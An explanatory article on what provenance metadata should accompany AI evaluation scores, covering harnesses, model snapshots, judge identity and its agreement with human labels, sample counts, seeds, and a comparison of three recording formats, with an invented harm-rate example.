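# Provenance metadata for AI evaluation results: judges, agreement statistics, sample sizes and seeds

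## What produces an evaluation score

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI model a set of tasks, marks its responses and turns the marks into a score. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, governments and outside testers run their own evaluations, and companies look at the scores when choosing which model to use. A result is the reported score for one model on one evaluation, such as "22% of responses were harmful" or "the model solved 61% of the problems".

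An evaluation score depends on both the model and the test setup: the questions, the software that puts them to the model, whatever marks the answers, the number of attempts and the random choices made along the way. Changing any part of the setup can change the score even if the model stays the same, so readers need to know the setup to interpret the score. Agreement on how to record it is recent and partial. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

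### The parts in the order in which they act

Much of the detail below comes from NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, including those that measure harm rates, but automated tests of both kinds have the same parts.

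The first factor in an evaluation score is the set of items, each of which is a single question, prompt or task. A benchmark is a published collection of items with a rule for scoring them. The score can rise or fall with the difficulty of the items and the chance that they appeared in the model's training data.

The score also depends on the model and its settings, which include the temperature (how readily the model picks a less likely next word), how much it reasons before answering, and whether its safeguards are on. The same model name can yield different scores if the developer has updated the model behind it, the tester has changed a setting, or a different company serves the model. Testers can avoid the first problem by naming a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version. NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for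 instance because one only allows shorter inputs or stores the model's weights at lower precision to save money.

The harness is the software that sends items to the model, collects its outputs and computes the score. It can change the score through exactly how it presents each item and how it extracts the answer from the reply. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Its published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, include 63.7 from one harness and 48.8 from another.

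A harness can also change the items without anyone intending it. Batzner and colleagues reran a set of benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford harness, and found that on one benchmark their run and the official run had selected different items, although both followed the same HELM recipe. They traced the mismatch to a change of row order in the underlying data-processing software.

The score also depends on the model's output. An output that is empty, cut short or garbled still gets a mark, which counts toward the score. For another benchmark in the same rerun, the official records for Pythia, a family of openly available models, contained empty replies, all scored zero. The rerun got real replies and low scores above zero. Someone who saw only the official zero would have taken it for a failure of reasoning, but the fault lay in how the model was served that day or in something closely related.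 The exact cause is not clear from the records.

The judge marks the outputs. If an item has one right answer, a few lines of code can mark it. If it does not, as with "is this reply harmful?", testers use either a language model with a marking prompt or a classifier trained for the purpose, and both count as judges. The judge usually works from a rubric, the written criteria for each mark. A stricter or more lenient judge changes the score even if the outputs are identical. NAAIMES accepts that prompts and settings may differ between models, since a prompt that suits one model can understate another's ability, but it recommends keeping the criteria, rubric and judge the same for every model in a comparison. It also recommends checking the judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

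Aggregation combines many scores into one, and the rule used can change what the final score measures. Suppose a model answers the same prompt five times and one reply is harmful. Averaging gives the prompt a harm score of 0.2, a majority vote classes the result as harmless, and a rule that counts any harmful reply classes it as harmful. All three rules are in use, and a tester worried about rare but severe failures has good reason to prefer the last.

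Less obvious choices also change a score. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues computed it for Meta's Llama-2-7B on one text collection. Dividing the total error by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) gave a perplexity of 5.47, while dividing it by the number of words gave 8.79. Researchers publish both kinds of figure as "perplexity".

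The last component is the reported number, with its label. The label can lead a reader to think the score covers more than it does, or to mistake a bad score for a good one. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on most programming tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the sentence "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", where MATH is a family of mathematics benchmarks. The number is an accuracy, published by the comparison site Artificial Analysis, on the advanced-mathematics portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in that family. The sentence is not false, but a reader could easily compare the number with a score from another benchmark in the family and draw a wrong conclusion.

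### What provenance metadata is

*PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, defines provenance in general as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For an evaluation, provenance metadata records who ran the test, on what, with which settings, and what marked the outputs.

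Provenance metadata differs from a log, which holds the prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts themselves. NAAIMES recommends that testers keep full logs of both the model's work and the judge's, and adds that these logs may be impossible to interpret later without a record of the model version, provider, code version and settings.

Provenance metadata describes one occasion on which somebody ran a benchmark on a model, so it also differs from a description of the benchmark or of the model. People mix these up more often. A benchmark might have 500 chemistry questions, and that would be true even if nobody ever ran it. A model's release date and number of parameters are likewise the same whatever tests it is given. Reuel and colleagues record the three kinds of information separately and join them only at the end. They complain that ordinary reporting reduces all of this to a model,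 a benchmark name and a score.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews several older documentation formats and concludes that they do not adequately record how an evaluation score was produced. Model Cards, a widely used format from 2019, have room for evaluation results but do not require the writer to tie each result to its benchmark, prompt and scoring method, though a careful writer could adapt them. Datasheets describe a dataset. BenchmarkCards help by describing a benchmark and how to read its scores, but they do not record what happened when a particular model was tested. Several groups have since proposed formats for recording this.

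It is sometimes unclear whether a detail belongs in a benchmark's description or in a result's provenance. A benchmark's documentation may name one judge, for example, while a tester uses a cheaper one. The documentation is still correct, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it to understand this tester's score. The record of a result should therefore name the judge that the tester actually used, even when this seems to repeat the documentation.

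### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Repeating, reproducing and replicating are ways to check a result, and they test different things. A run is one complete pass of a model through an evaluation, and a repeat is another run by the same people with the same materials and settings. To reproduce a result, someone else uses the original items, code, settings and judge to try to get the same score. To replicate a finding, someone gathers new materials, such as fresh prompts and their own judge, and sees whether the conclusion still holds.

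If a second laboratory reproduces a harm rate with the original judge, it has shown that the first laboratory ran its test as described, but not that the judge was accurate. A judge that wrongly marks cautious medical advice as harmful will do so in both laboratories. A replication with a different judge might reveal this error. However, when a replication gives a different rate, it can be hard to tell whether the prompts, the judge or an error in the original result caused the difference.

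Different authors give "reproduce" and "replicate" opposite meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted the literature of many fields and found that some authors use the words as above, some swap them, and some make no distinction. The usage above goes back to Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford. From about 1990 he required his students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command, and he called this reproducible research. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for an independent study with new data. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper, whose author offered little justification for it beyond finding it reasonable.

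The swapped meanings then spread. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, adopted them for its badges on papers whose results others have checked. In 2020, on the advice of a standards body, ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* that it would interchange the two definitions to match the rest of science. A "replicated" result in a 2018 computing paper may therefore be what a 2022 paper calls "reproduced", and the only safe way to tell is to check what the authors did.

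The science of physical measurement also defines repeatability and reproducibility, as two kinds of precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. Repeatability is precision when all the conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is precision when some of them change, such as the operator, the place or the instrument. These definitions suit evaluation scores rather well, since two runs seldom agree to the last decimal and it is more useful to know how far apart they are. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) points out that neither word, defined this way, means anything unless the conditions are known and stated. A tester states these conditions in the evaluation's provenance metadata.

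### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. No one ran this evaluation, and the figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

A tester wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers to risky requests. She sends it 400 risky prompts, once each, and a judge marks 88 of the answers harmful. She reports 22%.

She also checks the judge against people, using a validation set of 200 answers with verdicts from both. People marked 40 of the answers harmful and 160 harmless, and these human verdicts are the reference labels. The judge flags 34 of the 40 harmful answers and 16 of the 160 harmless ones.

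| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Judge: harmless | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, which is 34 out of 40, or 0.85 (left-hand column). Specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that the judge passes, which is 144 out of 160, or 0.90 (next column). Prevalence is the true share of harmful answers in the set, which is 40 out of 200, or 0.20.

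"True" here means "according to the reference labels". People also disagree about harm, and a different group of readers might have marked 35 answers harmful, or 50. The prevalence of 0.20 describes only the validation set. The tester set out to learn the true share of harmful answers among the original 400, and she has no human labels for those.

Someone who reads only "22% harmful" has none of this information and would need to ask four questions. One is who or what judged the answers. A small classifier and a large language model with a long rubric might disagree about many of the 400 answers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, including questions about the model's version, the date of access, the prompt and how the final score is computed.

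Another question is how well the judge agrees with people. The table shows this for the invented judge, and later calculations use it to produce Cohen's kappa (an agreement statistic) and a corrected harm rate. Without the table, he cannot tell how many of the 88 flagged answers were false alarms or how many harmful answers the judge missed.

The number of cases also matters. Eleven harmful answers out of 50 and 88 out of 400 both make 22%, but the smaller test's result depends much more on which prompts happened to be in it. The size of the validation set matters for the same reason, since the sensitivity of 0.85 comes from only 40 harmful answers.

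The score also depends on chance. The model generated its answers partly at random, and the judge may have done so too if it was a language model. The tester ran the test once. If she sent the same 400 prompts tomorrow, the judge might flag 81 answers or 97, and the reader can't tell from "22%" how large a difference to expect.

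## The fields that should accompany a result

The fields that readers need with a result such as "22% of responses were harmful" depend on how they want to use it. To interpret the result, they need to know what the number measured and how far to trust it. To compare it with another model's rate, they need to know whether the two tests were alike. To rerun the test, they need the items, code and settings. A seed, for example, helps with a rerun but has almost no bearing on what 22% means, whereas the judge's accuracy matters a great deal for interpreting a harm rate and isn't needed to rerun the test.

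### Who ran the test, and when

A record should name whoever ran the test and state their relationship to the model's developer, who has an obvious interest in a good score. Copying scores from one place to another can introduce errors in this field. Every Eval Ever, the public collection of results that Batzner and colleagues set up, attributes about 71% of its runs to alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. alphaXiv presumably ran few of those tests itself, so readers can learn from its name where a contributor found the score, but not who produced it. The collection's format therefore has separate fields for where a score came from (a document or an actual evaluation run) and whether the evaluator was the developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record.

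Contributors still disagree about how to fill in the evaluator's relationship. EvalEval, the coalition that hosts the format, listed 79 open comments in its July 2026 *Review summary*. They include the case of LLM Stats, a website that gathers scores from many sources. One proposal would record LLM Stats as the aggregator and judge independence by who produced the score. One commenter asks why only the relationship to the model's developer counts, since the people who made the benchmark may have an interest too. Another would replace the category with four names: the model's creator, the dataset's creator, the evaluator and the contributor. Anyone could then work out the relationships, though the same commenter admits that people don't write names consistently.

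A record also needs the date of the test, which is easy to confuse with the date the record was written. Every Eval Ever has a separate field for each but requires only the date of writing, presumably because contributors who copy a score from a leaderboard often cannot find out when the test took place. For a hosted model, the test date is more useful because it narrows down which version could have answered. Judging may need a separate date, since a tester can collect answers in March, mark them in May and mark them again in September with a newer judge.

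### The model, its provider and its settings

The model name a tester requests may not identify the model that replies. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, can log a request to "gpt-4o-mini" while the replies are labeled "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". When Batzner and colleagues convert such a log into their format, they use the dated name if the replies contain one. A tester who records only the requested name loses the date and may not be able to recover it.

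The record should also name the provider, since serving problems such as the empty Pythia replies can change a score. Over 98% of the results in Every Eval Ever do not identify the platform. One commenter in the EvalEval review wants to require the type of deployment and, if the weights are public, a link to them.

A tester who runs the model on her own machines should give the name and version of the inference engine (the program that runs the weights) and the numerical precision. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) show in *JudgeArena* why precision matters for a comparison. JudgeArena is a harness for benchmarks in which a judge chooses between two models' answers. To see whether larger models score higher, they tested open Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. For the two largest, they used versions with 8-bit weights, which take up less memory. Because they disclose this,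 readers can see that the largest models may differ from the others in precision as well as size.

The record should give the maximum length of a reply, along with the temperature and the other settings described earlier. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, the record should also list the tools and the limits on time or attempts.

A result should come with the limit on reply length and the number of replies cut off by it, because a reader who has neither has no reason to check whether the limit affected the scores. In a comparison of eight open models, Lushtaku and colleagues allowed most of them 49,152 tokens per reply, but the EuroLLM models cannot handle more than 4,096. About 24% of the smaller EuroLLM's replies reached the limit, against 0.1% of Olmo-3-7B's. They looked at some of the cut-off replies across the models and thought that many were degenerate anyway,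 so a higher limit might not have helped much.

### The items

A benchmark's name alone does not identify its items. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, has 500 prompts in version 0.1 and 750 in version 2.0. Using the same judge for both versions, Lushtaku and colleagues measured win rates of 81% on the older version and 50% on the newer one for Qwen3.5-9B, and 51% and 13% for Olmo-3-7B. The older version compares models with an early GPT-4 and the newer one with two more recent models, so stronger opponents probably account for part of the drop. A record that gave only "Arena-Hard" would not show which prompts or opponents were used.

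Testers often run only part of a benchmark. One of the example runs in the JudgeArena paper uses 30 of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The record of a partial run should identify the prompts used, either by listing them or by giving their hash, a short string calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one, so two people can check that they used the same prompts without exchanging them.

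Hashing the text of the items is safer than hashing their numbers. JudgeArena hashes the numbers of the selected items, while Every Eval Ever hashes each item's text together with its reference answer. If someone reorders the rows of a dataset, item 12 becomes a different question, but a hash of the item numbers stays the same. Something close to this happened in the HELM rerun described earlier, and Batzner and colleagues could see the mismatch because the two runs had no text hashes in common.

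The record should also show whether a score covers the whole benchmark or part of it. Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual exam, has a score for each language and an average over all of them. According to a comment in the EvalEval review, Every Eval Ever has no clean way to distinguish the average from the language scores, and another contributor has to guess which entries are averages.

### The harness and the metric

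The choice of harness can change a score by many points, as it did for LLaMA 65B, whose two MMLU scores were 63.7 and 48.8. Comparison is also harder when a developer tests its model on a harness designed around that model. The score still shows what the model can do with that software, but anyone who compared it with a rival's score on a general-purpose harness would credit the model with the software's contribution.

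For agents, the harness includes a scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools and takes its steps. A scaffold's effect can differ between models, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for it. Batzner and colleagues looked at results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Replacing a scaffold called CORE-Agent with Claude Code substantially raised one Claude Opus version's accuracy and lowered another's.

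The record should also include the harness version. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that scores from different versions of JudgeArena will most likely not be comparable, because the tasks and the code keep changing. A tester who wrote her own harness can give the commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code. In the EvalEval review, contributors discuss whether to enter "custom" or "unknown" when no standard harness applies. It would be better to keep both, using "custom" when the tester wrote her own code and could be asked for it, and "unknown" when whoever filled in the record could not find out what harness was used.

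The record should define the metric as well as name it. The two kinds of perplexity described earlier are a good example. If *L* is the model's total error on a text, token perplexity is *e* to the power of *L* divided by the number of tokens, and word perplexity is *e* to the power of *L* divided by the number of words. It follows that:

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens per word)

The exponent depends on how a model splits words into tokens, so it differs between models. For Llama-2-7B, the figures of 5.47 and 8.79 given earlier imply about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, Batzner and colleagues report 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies about 1.05. Llama's perplexity is about half of OPT's per token and about 72% of it per word. A reader who has only the label "perplexity" cannot convert between the two and could easily mistake a change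 of definition for a change in the model.

The record should at least state whether higher is better, the range of possible scores and how the item scores are combined into one number. A result on a familiar benchmark may not use the usual metric. JudgeArena uses AlpacaEval's original prompts, but by default its judge gives each answer a score out of ten. AlpacaEval's own judge chooses the better answer, and AlpacaEval then adjusts the win rate for length. Lushtaku and colleagues say that their absolute scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

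### The judge and its agreement with people

A record should identify the judge as precisely as the model under test, giving the judge's snapshot, provider, settings and prompt. If the judge gives graded marks, the record should also include the threshold. Chehbouni and colleagues complain that studies refer to "ChatGPT" without giving the version, omit settings and do not report the whole prompt.

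Even if readers know exactly which judge marked the answers, they need the results of a check against human labels to know how good it was. For yes-or-no verdicts, the most useful form is the four counts from a table like the one in the invented example (34, 16, 6 and 144). Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, kappa and the other common statistics from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from kappa alone.

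The check should use the same judge and prompt as the evaluation, on answers like the ones the judge marked, because a judge that is good at spotting insults may be poor at spotting dangerous chemistry. Chehbouni and colleagues find that people often assume a judge is valid because earlier studies validated it, and then use it for a new task without checking again.

It also helps to know which other judges the tester tried. Suppose she tests ten judge prompts on the same 200 labelled answers and keeps the one whose verdicts best match the human labels. Some of that prompt's advantage will be luck, so its agreement on those 200 answers will tend to overstate its agreement on new ones. She can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of labelled answers and measuring agreement on another. Either way, the record should state how many candidates she tried and which answers she used to choose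 between them.

### Counts, exclusions, uncertainty and seeds

The metadata should include the number of items, answers per item, runs, and answers that received a verdict. The number of verdicts is often lower than the other counts imply, because an API may fail, a model may return nothing, or a judge may reply with something the harness cannot read. The tester then has to decide how to treat the affected item.

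An example run file from Lushtaku and colleagues shows how the treatment of ties and missing verdicts affects a win rate. In a run of 30 comparisons, one model won 3, lost 23 and tied 2, and 2 comparisons had no verdict. The file gives a win rate of 0.143, which is 4 divided by 28, so a tie counts as half a win and comparisons without a verdict are excluded. Counting those comparisons as losses would have given 0.133, and excluding both them and the ties would have given 0.115. The differences are small here, but they could be large for a model whose answers often confuse the judge. Readers need the counts as well as the win rate to work out which rule was applied.

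Missing marks can also turn into wrong answers after the test. When Batzner and colleagues convert logs from the widely used lm-eval-harness into item-level records, an item without a numerical mark gets a score of zero and the label "incorrect". The published overall score does not change, but anyone recalculating the average from the converted items could get a lower number and not know why. A separate value for "no mark" would prevent this.

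An uncertainty figure needs a note on how it was calculated and which source of chance it covers. Lushtaku and colleagues calculate 95% intervals with the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random resamples of their data to see how much a statistic varies. They did this for two measures of how well a judge, Gemma-4-31B-IT, matches people. On individual comparisons, its kappa was 0.17, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.20. They resampled prompts for this interval, so it covers chance in the choice of prompts. On the ranking of 20 models, its correlation with people was 0.72, with a wider interval from 0.36 to 0.91. Here they resampled the models, of which there were only 20, so the interval covers chance in the choice of models.

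The record should list every seed the tester set, or say so if she set none. One evaluation may use several seeds, for example to choose the items, generate the model's answers, generate the judge's verdicts and draw the bootstrap resamples. An entry such as "seed: 42" doesn't show which of these steps it controlled.

### How three formats hold this information

Every Eval Ever, JudgeArena's run file and LLJ Cards have different purposes, and each leaves out something that the others include.

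Every Eval Ever is meant to hold any result from any source. Each record is a structured text file about one run of one model. In version 0.2.2, the main file must include the format version, an identifier, the date the record was written, the source, the harness, the model and the list of results. Each result must have an evaluation name, a dataset, a metric definition and a score. The date of the test, the generation settings and a companion file of individual prompts, answers and marks are optional.

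These requirements are easy to meet, because a contributor can enter "unknown" for both the name and the version of the harness. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept partial records so they could include existing results that a stricter standard would have excluded. By May 2026 they had more than 200,000 results. However, a record can pass every automatic check and still contain too little information to interpret. For example, the invented tester could submit her 22% without mentioning that a judge was involved.

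They also chose not to treat two records with matching settings as the same evaluation, because the runs may differ in some unrecorded way. Each run gets its own identifier, and conflicting results stay in the collection. For example, it keeps both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B as valid records. This is sensible for an archive, but anyone who analyses the data has to find the duplicates.

An optional block called llm_scoring describes the judge. In version 0.2.0 of the format, a tester who uses this block must name at least one judge and give the prompt. The tester can also add each judge's temperature and, if there are several judges, their weights and the rule for combining their verdicts. The uncertainty block has fields for a standard error, a confidence interval, a standard deviation, the number of samples and the method.

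Neither that definition nor the published field lists for version 0.2.2 include a named field for judge agreement or a seed. The closest to judge agreement is a place for a human or expert baseline score. In the invented validation set, that score would be 20%, the share of answers that people marked harmful. It would not show whether the judge agreed with them, since a judge could also flag 20% of the answers but choose entirely different ones.

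A tester can store kappa or a seed in an extra field she names herself, but somebody searching thousands of records would have to guess the name. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if some harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and they expected others to be able to report it. These criteria may explain why kappa and seeds have no standard fields, because a field for a neglected practice would have trouble meeting them.

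JudgeArena writes its run file automatically, so the tester cannot forget to fill it in. The file contains the exact command, the settings, the software versions, the commit, the start and end times, the counts and a list of the output files. The settings include defaults, because a later version of the harness may change them. The file also contains hashes of the judge's instructions and of the selected item numbers. If the instruction hashes differ between two runs, a reader knows that the instructions changed, even if nobody reported it.

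Lushtaku and colleagues write that the code version, software versions, settings, command and prompt hashes are enough to reconstruct any evaluation. They also concede that some computations on graphics cards vary from run to run and that hosted models can change, so their claim is reasonable for the set-up of a test but too strong for its score. They say that they seed all the random components, but their description of the file has no separate field for seeds. A seed typed into the command would be recorded as part of it.

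The run file has no field for agreement either, so someone with only the file would not learn that Gemma-4-31B-IT had a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is not as bad as it looks, because people disagree a lot about which of two good answers is better, and the authors got only 0.2 when they judged 200 prompts by hand. A reader would still want to know it.

LLJ Cards is a questionnaire that a person answers in prose. Questions 22 to 25 cover the trial stage. The user states which models, prompts and configurations she tried, whether she reports how they did, and whether she tested the judge for validity (whether it measures the right thing) and reliability (whether it does so consistently). Questions 32 to 37 cover the final judge's version, date of access, prompt and scoring, all mentioned earlier, as well as its settings, whether the model is proprietary,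 what it cost and why the user reports the score in the form she does. Questions 38 to 41 cover the metrics and baselines used to check the judge, results broken down by group, the validity of the scores and the limitations of the process.

Chehbouni and colleagues thus devote more space to agreement than the other two formats do. None of their 45 questions mentions the number of items or a seed, although a careful user might list the judge's seed among its settings. Their questions also prompt users to give reasons, which a structured file rarely has room for, but prose answers are hard to compare across hundreds of results.

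| | Every Eval Ever | JudgeArena run file | LLJ Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge identity | Optional block; needs a judge and its prompt if the tester uses it | Judge's name, settings and prompt hashes | Questions on version, date of access, settings and prompt |
| Agreement with people | No named field | No field | Questions on validity, reliability, metrics and baselines |
| Sample size | Optional fields | Automatic counts of prompts, answers and missing verdicts | No question |
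| Seeds | No named field | No separate field; visible if part of the command | No question; could go under settings |

A tester who wants all four currently has to combine formats or add her own fields. The simplest combination is an automatically generated run file for the settings and counts, plus a short description of how she validated the judge.

### A filled record for the invented example

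How much detail a field needs depends on its use. A reader interpreting a harm rate needs the gist of the rubric in the judge's prompt, such as whether a vague answer to a dangerous question counts as harmful. Someone comparing two rates can check whether the prompt hashes match. Someone rerunning the test needs the full text, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash. For items that are too dangerous to publish, a tester can release the hash to everyone and the text only to people they trust.

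The record below is for the tester who reported 22%. The example and all its details are invented. The last column gives each field's main use, though someone rerunning the test would want nearly all the fields.

| Field | Entry | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Independent tester with no ties to the developer | Interpret |
| Dates | Answers from 12 May 2026; verdicts from 13 May 2026 | Rerun |
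| Model | Model M, snapshot of 2 April 2026 | Interpret |
| Provider | The developer's own API | Compare |
| Generation settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 2,000 tokens; safeguards on | Compare |
| Items | Risky-prompt set, version 1.2, all 400 prompts; hash of the text: 7c1e… | Compare |
| Harness | Tester's own code, commit 4f2a… | Rerun |
| Metric | Share of answers with a harmful verdict; lower is better | Interpret |
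| Judge | Judge J, snapshot of 10 March 2026; temperature 0; marks from 1 to 5; prompt hash: b93d… | Compare |
| Threshold | A mark of 4 or 5 counts as harmful | Compare |
| Choice of judge | Best of three prompts on 50 other labelled answers | Interpret |
| Agreement | 200 labelled answers, separate from the 400: both harmful 34; judge only 16; people only 6; neither 144; kappa 0.69 | Interpret |
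| Counts | 400 prompts; one answer each; one run; 88 harmful verdicts | Interpret |
| Exclusions | None; all 400 answers received a verdict | Interpret |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 2.1 percentage points, for the choice of prompts only | Interpret |
| Seeds | None; the API does not accept them | Rerun |

Suppose that another tester reports a harm rate of 15% for a different model. Her record has the same item hash but a different hash for the judge's prompt. This shows the reader that both models faced the same prompts but were marked under different instructions, so he cannot attribute the seven-point gap to the models. If both testers kept the models' answers, either can run the same judge and prompt over both sets and see how much of the gap remains.

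## What identifies a judge

The two invented testers with harm rates of 22% and 15% used the same prompts but gave their judges different instructions. Instructions alone can produce a gap that large, as Zhang found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). Zhang collected six models' answers to HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark them all under 12 judge prompts that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate was 13.3% under one judge prompt and 37.5% under another, although its answers were the same.

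A model's name does not identify a judge, since all 12 rates could truthfully carry the label "judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6". *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of six things: the exact weights, the template that formats the prompt, the rubric, the settings for generating text, the parser (the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply) and the software that serves the model. Under this definition, changing any of the six creates a new judge.

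This definition covers most published scores if it also allows for judge inputs beyond the answer, a threshold for graded marks, and a rule for combining the verdicts of several judges. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, so a report has to give the snapshot name and date of access instead.

| Part of the judge | A change that makes it a different judge |
|---|---|
| Model | A new snapshot, or an update under the old name |
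| Prompt and rubric | A reworded sentence about what counts as harmful |
| Input | Adding a reference answer, the tested model's reasoning or its tool calls |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature or a lower limit on reasoning |
| Parser | Accepting verdicts with extra formatting around them |
| Threshold | Counting a mark of 3 out of 5 as harmful |
| Combination rule | Replacing a majority vote with "any judge flags it" |

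Under this definition, even correcting a typo makes a new judge. That is sensible for a record, because nobody knows in advance which edits matter. Two judges may still be interchangeable in practice, which a tester can check by running both on the same stored answers.

### Hard cases

Rewording a judge's prompt can change the measured harm rate. Zhang tested 12 prompts in four groups of three, and the prompts in each group differed only in their wording. Rewording moved DeepSeek V3's harm rate by up to 20.1 points, but GPT-4.1's by only 2.1. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" generally gave higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", but other phrases changed too, so the cause is unclear. The effect also varied by subject: the rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while the judge marked no harassment answers as harmful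 under any prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so he could not determine which prompt was most accurate.

The judge's input can matter as much as its instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had 13 judges mark answers to factual questions against a reference answer, then mark the same answers against a different reference. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 64.2%, probably because the new reference conflicted with what the model had learned in training and the model did not always follow the reference. Leaving information out can also cause errors. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) gave three judges a record of an AI agent's actions and asked how severe an attack had been. All three scored every level 6 attack, the highest severity, as level 4, because they rated the worst single action and missed the later step that made it worse.

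A hosted model can change under the same name. Usami and colleagues could confirm only the name that the service reported for their hosted judges. A dated snapshot is better, but Zhang and Yang (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that even this does not guarantee frozen weights. A tester can look for changes by having the judge mark the same stored answers every month, but she first needs to know how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun of the judge on 500 Arena-Hard prompts moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Without that baseline, a tester could mistake this variation for a model update.

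If the provider retires the model behind a judge, the judge's identity stays the same but nobody can use the judge again. Its old verdicts are still a valid record, but no new model can get a comparable score. A tester who kept the old models' answers can have a replacement judge mark them along with the new model's answers, but a tester who kept only the scores has to generate the old models' answers again.

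A record treats a jury of three as one judge, identified by all three members and the rule that combines their verdicts. That rule has to cover missing votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, first planned to use six judges and take a majority only where all six gave a valid verdict. They later dropped one judge and counted ties and missing verdicts as abstentions, and they disclosed both changes. A jury's designers also choose which errors to favour. The jury in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passes 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones, because its designers tuned it to miss as few hazardous responses as possible. The same members with a different rule could produce a much lower harm rate.

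Some judges refuse to give a verdict, or give one that the parser cannot read. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests, and three of the five judges refused none. Unreadable verdicts can be far more common. Usami and colleagues asked for verdicts in a strict format, and their parser rejected 211 of 612 replies from one local model, Devstral Small 2, because the model had put formatting marks around them. A less strict parser might have accepted most of these, so the parser is part of the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ask testers to log the parser and whatever the software does when parsing fails.

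A judge's refusals need a separate count, because it may be most likely to refuse the most dangerous material. If the invented tester's judge had refused to mark 20 of the 400 answers and flagged 88 of the other 380, her harm rate would be 23.2% with the refusals excluded, 22% with them counted as harmless and 27% with them counted as harmful. If the judge refused to mark those answers because they were dangerous, 27% is probably closest to the true rate.

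### What happens when only the judge changes

Han and Kim tested whether changing the judge changes a ranking of models. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Five judges then compared the same answers, and Han and Kim ranked the nine models that wrote them by each judge's verdicts. The reported correlations imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 2 differently from the human voters, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered 6 differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. The votes reflect the taste of Arena's users, so closer agreement with them doesn't mean that Haiku is a better judge than the larger Opus in general.

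Testers without human labels often check a conclusion by repeating the test with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs with a clear human winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22, and both were wrong about the same pair, so the second judge added nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. When Han and Kim required Luna and Haiku to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. A second judge can therefore filter out a poor one's mistakes, but it can also leave many pairs without a conclusion. A tester with no human votes can't tell whether she has two good judges or one good and one poor.

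Replacing a judge with the next version of the same model can shift its scores. Zhang and Yang tested such replacements on 348 machine-learning research proposals, using three families of open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A constant shift like this is fairly easy to correct on average.

The other two families had problems that a constant correction can't fix. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model version worked normally on code reviews.

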